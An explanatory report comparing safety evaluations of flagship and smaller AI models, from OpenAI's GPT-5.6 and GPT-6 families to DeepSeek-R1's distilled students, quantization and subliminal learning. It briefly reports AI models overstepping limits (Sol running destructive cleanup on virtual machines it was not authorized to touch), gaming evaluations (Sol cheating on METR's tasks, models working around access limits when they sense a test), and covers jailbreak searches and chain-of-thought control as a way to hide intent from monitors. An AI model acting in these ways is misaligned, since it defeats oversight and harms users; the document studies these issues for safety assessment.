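When Anthropic tested its Haiku models directly, it found reasons to give them lighter safeguards than its larger models. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its small models and gave them the same High ratings as its flagship. In July 2026 it released three GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna, and rated all three High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI, Terra and Luna were the first smaller models in any of its model families to be rated High in any category.

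OpenAI had published the same ratings on June 26, when it offered the models only to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already rated High in cybersecurity, so a cheaper model that could match it was likely to be rated High too.

### OpenAI's earlier small models

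OpenAI kept changing how it reported on its small models. o3-mini had its own card, and o4-mini shared one. OpenAI then put its tests of GPT-5's mini and nano versions in an appendix and covered GPT-5.4 mini and nano in an addendum. If GPT-5.6 was the first family with small models rated High, none of these four GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 models had that rating.

OpenAI needed evidence other than the flagships' results to place the smaller models below the High threshold, because it treated the flagships as High. It treated the full-size GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It later treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity.

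| Small or mid-priced model | Form of the document | High in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and nano | Appendix to the GPT-5 card | Nothing, by OpenAI's July 2026 statement |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Addendum | Nothing, by the same statement |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (July 2026) | Card shared with the flagship | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | Follow-up card shared with a new Sol | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry |
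| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (October 2026) | Update card for these two models | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry |

### Biology: Terra outscores the flagship on one test

A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat that could cause severe harm. OpenAI thinks that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It compares the scores with thresholds that come from human experts:

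| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | 31% | 55.5% | Sol |
| Fixing errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 43.5% | Sol |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is rarely written down (60 questions) | 80% | 84.1% | Terra |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.0% | Sol |

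OpenAI found results above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated the whole family as High, which it called a precaution. Two of the tests may now be so easy that they no longer separate recent models, and studies of people doing real laboratory work could still change the conclusion.

Terra's first place among the three new models on the tacit-knowledge test is only weak evidence against the idea that a smaller model is never more capable than its flagship. Each of the 60 questions is worth 1.7 percentage points, and a different selection of questions could easily move a score by five points. OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the models, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. Terra may have come first partly because it refused more often. GPT-5.5 scored higher than all three new models, which OpenAI attributed to noise and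 to the test having become too easy.

The result is still a good reason to run the test on every model, because OpenAI could not have known in advance that Terra would do at least about as well as Sol on it.

### Hacking: Luna matches an earlier flagship

OpenAI's main hacking test has 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. The company picked challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model, had rarely solved. All three GPT-5.6 models passed the threshold for High. Sol solved 96.7%, which leaves the test little room to measure stronger models. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

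OpenAI found a similar ranking of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and Sol performed best.

These comparisons largely explain Luna's rating. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity, and a lower rating would have been hard to defend for a model about as good at hacking. This reverses the reliance argument, which uses a reference model below a threshold to show that a weaker model is safe. Here the reference model is above the threshold, which can show that an equally strong model needs safeguards. Developers rarely have a reason to argue this, because safeguards add costs and restrictions to a product they want to sell cheaply.

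The High label also covers a wide range of ability. Sol and Luna are both rated High, but Luna's hacking scores are closer to those of a model two releases older. Customers and regulators who see only the rating can't tell that the two differ in ability.

### What OpenAI and outsiders tested only on Sol

The GPT-5.6 card is 80 pages long, and much of it is about the flagship. All the outside tests of dangerous capability that it describes used Sol:

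- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two early versions of Sol and one without the usual refusals. On several expert-level biology tests, these had the highest scores it had ever recorded.
- Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in current hardware and software. Sol solved 19, and some of the flaws it found affected widely used systems.
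- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had Sol attack a simulated corporate network. Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.
- METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could finish alone, but Sol cheated so often that METR did not consider the result reliable. It judged from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research.
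- Apollo Research found no sign that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

OpenAI also ran its deployment simulations only on Sol. In these, it takes real past conversations, has the new model write the next reply and counts the violations. This estimates everyday behavior much better than deliberately hard prompts do. OpenAI predicted from the ChatGPT simulation that about 0.07% of Sol's replies would contain forbidden sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5.

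A second simulation used coding work inside OpenAI. Sol went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, but still rarely. In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

There are good reasons to concentrate expensive work on the flagship. If Sol can't do something dangerous, Luna probably can't either, and outside testers have limited time. But this reasoning doesn't extend to how a model behaves, as the tests that OpenAI ran on all three models show. Higher scores are better in every row:

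| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gore that OpenAI forbids | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Long conversations about self-harm | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Not overwriting the user's work | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Resisting instructions hidden in search and tool results | not reported | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Handling the most severe biology requests safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
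| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

Sol performed worst of the three in conversations about self-harm and best at leaving a user's files alone. Luna's score of 0.73 on overwriting is especially important because people use these models as coding agents, and OpenAI had already found that Sol sometimes destroyed things it should not have touched. Simulating Luna on the same work would have shown whether the cheapest model did this more often.

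OpenAI tested whether Sol and Terra could control their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra showed no such increase, so judging it by Sol's results would have made it seem slightly harder to monitor than it was. The test doesn't show how Luna compares.

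Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a review of the preview version of the card, calls it "a light read" and says it lacks many things that Anthropic's cards include. This criticism applies more strongly to Terra and Luna, because much of the card is about Sol. However, AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an assessment by an Irish research group, found a public summary of Luna's training data on OpenAI's site but no equivalent for Sol or Terra.

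### Using Sol to rule out the Critical level

A High rating left open whether the models might be Critical, the level at which OpenAI requires protections even during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI tested Sol for this directly by giving it the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and enough computing power to search for flaws for days. Sol found credible memory flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete working one. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they were "smaller and less capable on proxy evals", such as the capture-the-flag challenges.

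This is a better reliance argument than the one Google made for Gemini 3 Flash. The failed attacks on real software directly support premise 1, that the reference model is below the threshold. Irregular's results also fit this premise, since Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges. But Sol did find serious flaws, so it was closer to the threshold than "not Critical" alone suggests.

OpenAI also tested premise 2, that the small variants are no more capable, specifically for hacking, the domain that mattered here. Google had written only that Flash was less capable in general. OpenAI compared all three models, and Sol scored highest on the capture-the-flag challenges and on ExploitGym. Those tests are much shorter than a campaign against a browser, but Luna would be unlikely to outperform Sol on a full campaign if it were worse at every step.

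Premise 3, that the models were tested with comparable effort, is only partly true. OpenAI put all three models through the shorter tests but gave only Sol the long search with heavy computing power. This could matter because Luna is cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run many more copies of it. But OpenAI's account of Sol's failures suggests that running more copies would not have helped much. Sol generated plenty of leads, but its main weakness was in judging which ones to pursue and how to turn a crash into a usable attack, and Luna is unlikely to be better at this.

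Premise 4, that the safeguards are no weaker, is false for Luna, which lacks one layer of protection that Sol and Terra have. This affects how much harm people could do with Luna at its level of ability, but it does not affect the rating, because Critical describes what a model can do before any safeguards are applied.

OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends on the same kind of inference, but it did not make the argument explicit. It reported that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical and gave scores only for Sol on the three relevant tests:

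| Test | Threshold | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a virus shell will package well (correlation) | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Picking the protein that binds its target | 30% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Designing DNA that binds better than a free tool's designs | 90% | 13.7% | 13.8% |

The inference is weaker here because these scores don't follow general ability. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5% on the protein test, well above the newer GPT-5.5, and a higher-compute version of GPT-5.5 beat Sol at designing DNA. Terra or Luna might therefore have beaten Sol on one of the three tests. That hardly matters for the last two, where Sol was far from the threshold. Sol was fairly close on the virus-shell test, so that test would have been worth running on Terra.

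### Different safeguards for each model

OpenAI wrote that it had matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. It trained all three models to refuse dangerous requests and runs them under a two-stage monitor. First, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking. A second model then reasons about the content of flagged conversations and blocks answers that are too risky.

Sol and Terra have an additional safeguard, activation classifiers. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it produces each word. A classifier trained on them can sometimes recognize that the model is about to write something harmful. The system then stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs on the content, and resumes only if the content is not harmful. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI must train the classifiers separately for each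 one.

Luna runs without the activation classifiers that OpenAI uses on Sol and Terra. These classifiers are also part of the first stage of monitoring, so Luna has fewer ways to flag a conversation for the second stage. This may be reasonable for a weaker model, and Luna's refusals were about as good as Sol's in tests without any monitoring. But OpenAI published no evidence of what the classifiers would have added. It reported that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the hacking cases, but not how these figures differ between models. A separate catch rate for Luna would show whether its lighter protection is good enough.

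The most detailed attack results also concern Sol. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many forbidden requests. Under the best jailbreak, Sol could solve 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI improved them. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further work to turn up more.

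The weaker models are also part of the safeguards for the stronger one, Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol's protections against hacking block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also block some harmless requests. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can therefore retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Letting users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model is a sensible way to help a programmer with an innocent question about a security flaw. But attackers can retry just as easily, so the less capable model receives a disproportionate share of suspicious requests. Little harm can follow if that model is well below the danger threshold, but Terra and Luna are also rated High, and OpenAI's card does not name the fallback models. OpenAI could test the arrangement by measuring how many harmful prompts that Sol's safeguards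 block succeed on the fallback model.

### The August version of Luna

In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary conversations in ChatGPT. Luna, which was rated High in two areas, became the default on the free plan and the inexpensive Go plan. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that the company also stopped limiting how many text messages free users could send.

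The July version stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so for a time OpenAI offered two different models called GPT-5.6 Luna. It documented the new models in a follow-up card, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and rated both High in the same two areas.

The evidence on Luna was mixed. It scored 83.0% on the tacit-knowledge test with refusals counted as correct, higher than the new Sol, and was above the threshold on three of the four biology tests. In hacking, it passed the threshold on the capture-the-flag challenges but fell below it on CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their code.

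OpenAI also tested the models in simulated networks, where they had to plan and complete an entire attack. It counted a scenario as passed if one attempt in 16 succeeded:

| Model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 8 of 13 |

Luna did worst of the five, although a difference of one scenario means little. A developer that wanted to lower Luna's rating could have cited this table and the CVE-Bench result, but OpenAI kept it at High. Anthropic got similarly mixed results when it tested Haiku 4.5 on virology, and it chose the lower level. The companies' thresholds differ, so both could be right, but OpenAI's choice is the safer default when tests disagree. It was also an easy choice, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards in July.

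OpenAI took several shortcuts in the August assessment. It ran the hacking tests on near-final versions of the models, explaining that it had added no new hacking-related training afterward. It also skipped the virus-shell test, explaining that the models had already scored below the thresholds on the other two biology tests for Critical, so a third result could not change the outcome under its majority rule.

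OpenAI gave less explanation for skipping the AI self-improvement tests. It wrote that the new Sol had similar capabilities to the July version, which had been below High. It gave no separate reason for Luna, so readers have to assume that a smaller model would do no better than Sol.

OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity by citing the models' similarity to their July counterparts. For Luna, this conclusion depends on two inferences, because OpenAI had relied on the July Sol to place the July Luna below Critical. However, the simulated networks provide a direct check, since a model that fails five of 13 practice attacks is very unlikely to be able to break into hardened systems on its own.

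In the follow-up card, OpenAI also measured ordinary behavior at the lowest reasoning settings, which it had not done in the July card. Most people use ChatGPT at these settings, and a model that reasons less may make different mistakes. Free users got a model that was more dangerous than the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant, but also more accurate. Luna's rate of factual errors was over 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on two other sets.

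### GPT-6: the flagship reaches Critical

Sol was the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but it is a middle tier in GPT-6, where the flagship is Astra. Comparing Sol across the two generations therefore means comparing models from different tiers. Luna is the small model in both families.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, returning to the approach it had taken with GPT-5 a year earlier, when it covered the small models in an appendix to a larger model's report.

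OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 flagship, Sol, below Critical and used that as evidence that Terra and Luna were also below it. The GPT-6 flagship, Astra, did reach Critical, so OpenAI could not make the same argument for the cheaper GPT-6 models.

On October 7, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and published a separate report on them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment. A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), summarizes the 24-page report. OpenAI rated both models High but below Critical in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It kept the safeguards from GPT-5.6.

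According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), paying subscribers received Sol from October 7, and people on the free and Go plans received Luna from October 8.

Many results in the October report were better than before. Both models were better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attackers who adapt over several messages. Luna withstood 99.79% of attempts to make it ignore a developer's instructions, slightly less than Sol's 99.99%.

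Luna, the smaller model, did better than Sol on another test, which checks whether a model works around limits on what it may access. Luna got around them in 15.9% of cases and Sol in 28%, both improvements on GPT-5.6. OpenAI warned against reading too much into these results, because the models increasingly noticed that they were being tested and often used the artificial setting to justify doing something they should not. Some also mistook an ordinary restriction for a malicious instruction and ignored it. The scores may therefore not reflect how either model behaves in real work.

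### Luna's results on tests for teenagers

The clearest decline was in tests for users under 18, which OpenAI had introduced with the August card. These tests use difficult examples from real conversations to check whether a model follows stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. One category, emotional reliance, checks whether a model encourages a teenager to depend on it, for example by presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

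GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 on the emotional reliance test, and 华尔街见闻 reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734. If the score is the share of safe answers, as in OpenAI's other content tests, unsafe answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. News Wire described the teen-safety results as mixed, with declines on some tests.

OpenAI chooses hard cases for these tests and warns that the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in normal use, so the numbers don't mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations go wrong. ChatGPT also has protections outside the model, such as break reminders and parental controls. But almost four times as many failures on the same kind of test is a large increase, and it occurred in the model that OpenAI gives to all free users.

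The card for the flagship, Astra, would have led readers to expect an improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. OpenAI had built the new protections for teenagers into Astra's later training. If it had published only the Astra card and an accurate note that Luna was a less capable relative, readers would have missed the decline.

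None of this has much to do with dangerous capabilities. A model can encourage a lonely teenager to rely on it without being good at biology or hacking, and a weaker model may be worse at recognizing that it should not. OpenAI could find the problem only by testing Luna.

Publishing the score did not fix the problem, and OpenAI released the model the same week. A safety report is more useful when the developer states beforehand how large a decline it would accept and what it would do if the decline were larger, particularly when the model replaces the default for free users.

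### Addenda after October

OpenAI's index of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, lists a further addendum on GPT-6 Luna, dated October 29. It was the third document to cover Luna in less than six weeks, after the September appendix and the October update. The index also lists an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a new version of the mid-priced model.

The Astra card is an awkward basis for a report on GPT-6.1 Terra because much of it describes protections for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity. Terra needs either the same protections or evidence that it can do without them. The best evidence would be hacking results for Terra itself. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested thoroughly and placed below Critical, could also work if it showed that Terra is no better at hacking.

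Frequent short updates have an advantage over a single long report, because developers now change models every few weeks and old results go out of date. But frequent updates make it harder to tell which results apply to the model someone is using. In August, OpenAI dealt with this by labeling each version with its month of release and listing the products that used it. If every addendum gave the same information in two lines at the top, a parent or business customer could see which version of Luna the scores apply to.

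## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: what distillation does to safety training

OpenAI makes both Luna and the flagships it compares Luna with, so it knows how all of them were built. No single company knew that about the six small models whose weights DeepSeek published in January 2025 alongside its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek made them by training four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 written answers.

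R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the six students have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported these scores:

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 (competition math) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
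| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

All six distilled models scored below R1, but ability carried over unevenly. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition math and well below it on science. Distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. A 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with only reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the math test, 26 points below the distilled version.

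DeepSeek published far less about the students' safety. In their model card, it gave benchmark scores, license terms and instructions for running the students, and wrote that they "can be utilized in the same manner as Qwen or Llama models." The safety report in the R1 paper covers R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without R1's reasoning training, but none of the students. The report uses scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, so it came out months after people began downloading the students.

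That report covers harmful content and jailbreaks in many languages. It doesn't test whether R1 is near a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking. The distilled models are probably weaker than R1 in both areas, which would satisfy premise 2 of the reliance argument. But premise 1, that the reference model is below the threshold, has no support.

The distilled models also lack a safeguard that R1 has on DeepSeek's own service, where a filter flags risky conversations and a second model reviews them. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's 1,120 test questions without this safeguard and 8.5% with it. Jailbreaks made the difference much larger. The downloadable weights don't include the safeguard, and DeepSeek advised developers to build their own.

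### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

The temperature, τ, is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher responding to a risky request gives the possible first words "Sorry", "While" and "Sure" scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2.

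The classic method, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, has the student learn from these softened probabilities as well as from correct answers:

1. The teacher and the student read the same text, and each predicts the next token.
2. The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(correct token), which is large when the student gave the correct token a low probability.
3. The second part compares the teacher's softened probabilities, q, with the student's, p. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)), which is zero only if the two match exactly.
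4. The total loss is (1 − a) × cross-entropy + a × τ² × KL(q‖p), where *a* sets how much weight the teacher gets. The factor τ² is there because softening shrinks the training signal by roughly that amount.
5. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss and leaves the teacher unchanged.

In the example, the student would learn that "Sorry" is the likeliest opening and also how close the teacher came to saying something else.

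DeepSeek used a simpler method, training each student to predict the teacher's written answers token by token. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the answer, −Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)), where *x* is the question and *y* the teacher's text. The training data includes the teacher's "Sorry" but not the probabilities of the alternatives, although the student can learn something about those from many samples. This method doesn't require the teacher's internal scores and works even when the two models divide text into different tokens, which makes it practical when the teacher and student come from different companies.

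### Why refusals may not carry over

In both methods, the loss is computed only on prompts in the training set. If the set contains no dangerous requests, the loss doesn't directly reward the student for refusing them. Its responses to them then depend on what the starting model had learned and how the new training generalizes.

DeepSeek's data was mostly technical. Of 804,745 samples, about 395,000 were math, 211,000 were code, and 20,000 were science and logic. The remaining 178,000 were general, including creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions. The breakdown has no safety category, but DeepSeek reused part of V3's training data for the general samples, and some of that may have contained refusals.

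For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. This step would have removed any refusals the teacher produced on math problems, since a refusal is not a correct answer.

The order of training also mattered, because DeepSeek took the reasoning answers used to train the distilled models from an unfinished version of R1, before its last round of reinforcement learning. In that round, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless answers, using a separate model it had trained on 106,000 examples labeled safe or unsafe. The distilled models learned from reasoning data produced before this safety training, and DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning of their own. A reader who knew only that they were "distilled from R1" might reasonably have assumed that the data came from R1 after its safety training.

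### Safety tests before and after distillation

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecom company China Unicom. It tested all six students and six related models that had not gone through distillation, using a Chinese-language benchmark called CHiSafetyBench. The benchmark has two parts. The first uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognizes risky content, such as discrimination or rights violations. The second has risky questions that a model should decline, ideally while offering responsible guidance. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after distillation.

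| Student | Recognizing risky content | Declined risky questions | Gave responsible guidance | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0% → 1.3% |
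| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed, although they concluded that distillation generally made the models less safe. Four of the six models got worse at recognizing risky content, and all four Qwen models got worse at giving responsible guidance. Four models gave harmful answers less often after distillation, while two that had given none before gave some. Those two increases were small. The percentages imply that, out of 463 questions, the distilled 14B model answered six harmfully and the distilled 32B model four.

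The most consistent decline was on questions about discrimination, where all six students did worse, by 2 to 25 percentage points. An average over all topics would have hidden the decline in the 8B student, whose overall accuracy rose by seven points.

The comparison also has a flaw. Zhang and colleagues used the "Instruct" version of each starting model as the baseline, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse some requests. According to DeepSeek's paper, five of the six students started from versions without that training. For those five, the test can't show that distillation destroyed safety training, because the student never had it. The test does show how the student compares with the ordinary chat model of the same size, which may be more useful to a customer.

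Only the 70B student started from an Instruct model, so only its results are a before-and-after comparison. After distillation, it was worse at recognizing risky content, especially discrimination, where its accuracy fell from 77% to 62%. But it declined slightly more of the risky questions and gave half as many harmful answers. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the benchmark scores that DeepSeek published.

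R1's results would also have been a poor guide to the distilled models' safety. The China Unicom team had tested R1 on the same benchmark in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). R1 declined 67.6% of the risky questions and gave no harmful answers. Each of the six distilled models declined fewer and gave at least a few harmful answers.

A student can also learn to write reasoning that looks careful without learning to decide carefully. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, for some prompts, whether the 8B Llama student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning, and first sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. The 7B Qwen student behaved similarly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, reached its decision more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation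 may be part of the reason, because a student copies the teacher's reasoning instead of discovering what works. This is a hypothesis based on only a few models, but it is a good reason to test a student's refusals with many different wordings.

Developers can add the missing safety training afterward. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 samples, a mixture of safety examples and step-by-step reasoning. The models' refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18 percentage points, their accuracy in recognizing risky content rose by 11 points, and they kept nearly all of their reasoning ability. The new data covered some of the same topics as the benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. Their dataset was about a sixteenth the size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning set, so DeepSeek probably saved little by leaving out safety data.

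### Quantization and pruning

Quantization and pruning raise a different problem from distillation because they start from a model that already has its safety training. Quantization can be done by rounding the model's weights, without any new training examples. If the model strongly favors refusing a request, a small rounding error is unlikely to change its answer, but if the choice is close, the error can change it in either direction. A compressed model could therefore keep its average benchmark scores and still answer some borderline requests differently, so developers should rerun their refusal tests on the compressed version.

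OpenAI avoided much of this uncertainty with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each during post-training, the stage that includes safety training, so the models learned to refuse with those weights already rounded. The larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes, compared with roughly 234 at 16 bits per weight. If someone else compresses the weights further, OpenAI's results no longer describe exactly the same model.

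Pruning is riskier because the retraining that usually follows has the same weakness as distillation. Retraining only on math and code can restore the model's benchmark scores without restoring its refusals.

### Subliminal learning

Checking what the training data contains isn't always enough. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.

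*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design used by Cloud and colleagues. They instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mentions cats. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone and ask it ordinary questions. The student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, and may even answer with cat puns. They found the same kind of transfer with misaligned behavior, which makes the effect relevant to safety.

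The effect appears when the teacher and the student start from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights θ, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher a small distance to θ + εd, where *d* is the direction of the change. For any input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

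d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student toward the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away in that direction. If the two models start from different weights, they have different matrices and the guarantee disappears. The calculation covers a single small step and a teacher that was itself fine-tuned, so it doesn't fully explain the experiments in which the teacher merely received an instruction.

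Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in a 7B Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This takes much less compute than training the whole model. If the paper is right, developers who train all of a student's weights have less to worry about. Its evidence comes from open-weight models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether LoRA explains the results in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

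Subliminal learning probably had little effect on R1's distilled models, because R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base and they were trained from Qwen and Llama models. The same reasoning applies to a mini model trained from scratch, since its starting weights differ from the flagship's. The effect matters more when a developer trains a new version of a model on the output of an older version with the same base. Filtering the data for bad content may not be enough then, and the developer needs to test the finished model for the older version's known traits.

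### gpt-oss-20b: dangerous-capability tests only on the larger model

OpenAI made both gpt-oss models and could have tested them equally, but it ran its dangerous-capability tests only on gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, explains that the company focused on "the more capable" of the two.

The tests were unusually demanding. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing, and its developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards later. OpenAI therefore imitated what an attacker might do, using reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on biology data with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. Neither version reached OpenAI's High capability threshold. In simulated networks, none of the models OpenAI tested could complete an attack,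 even with hints.

OpenAI did test how both models behave, and it published their ordinary benchmark scores. Higher is better except in the last row:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 with tools (competition math) | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
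| Safe answers to difficult requests about violent crime | 0.817 | 0.744 |
| Not revealing the system prompt | 0.832 | 0.881 |
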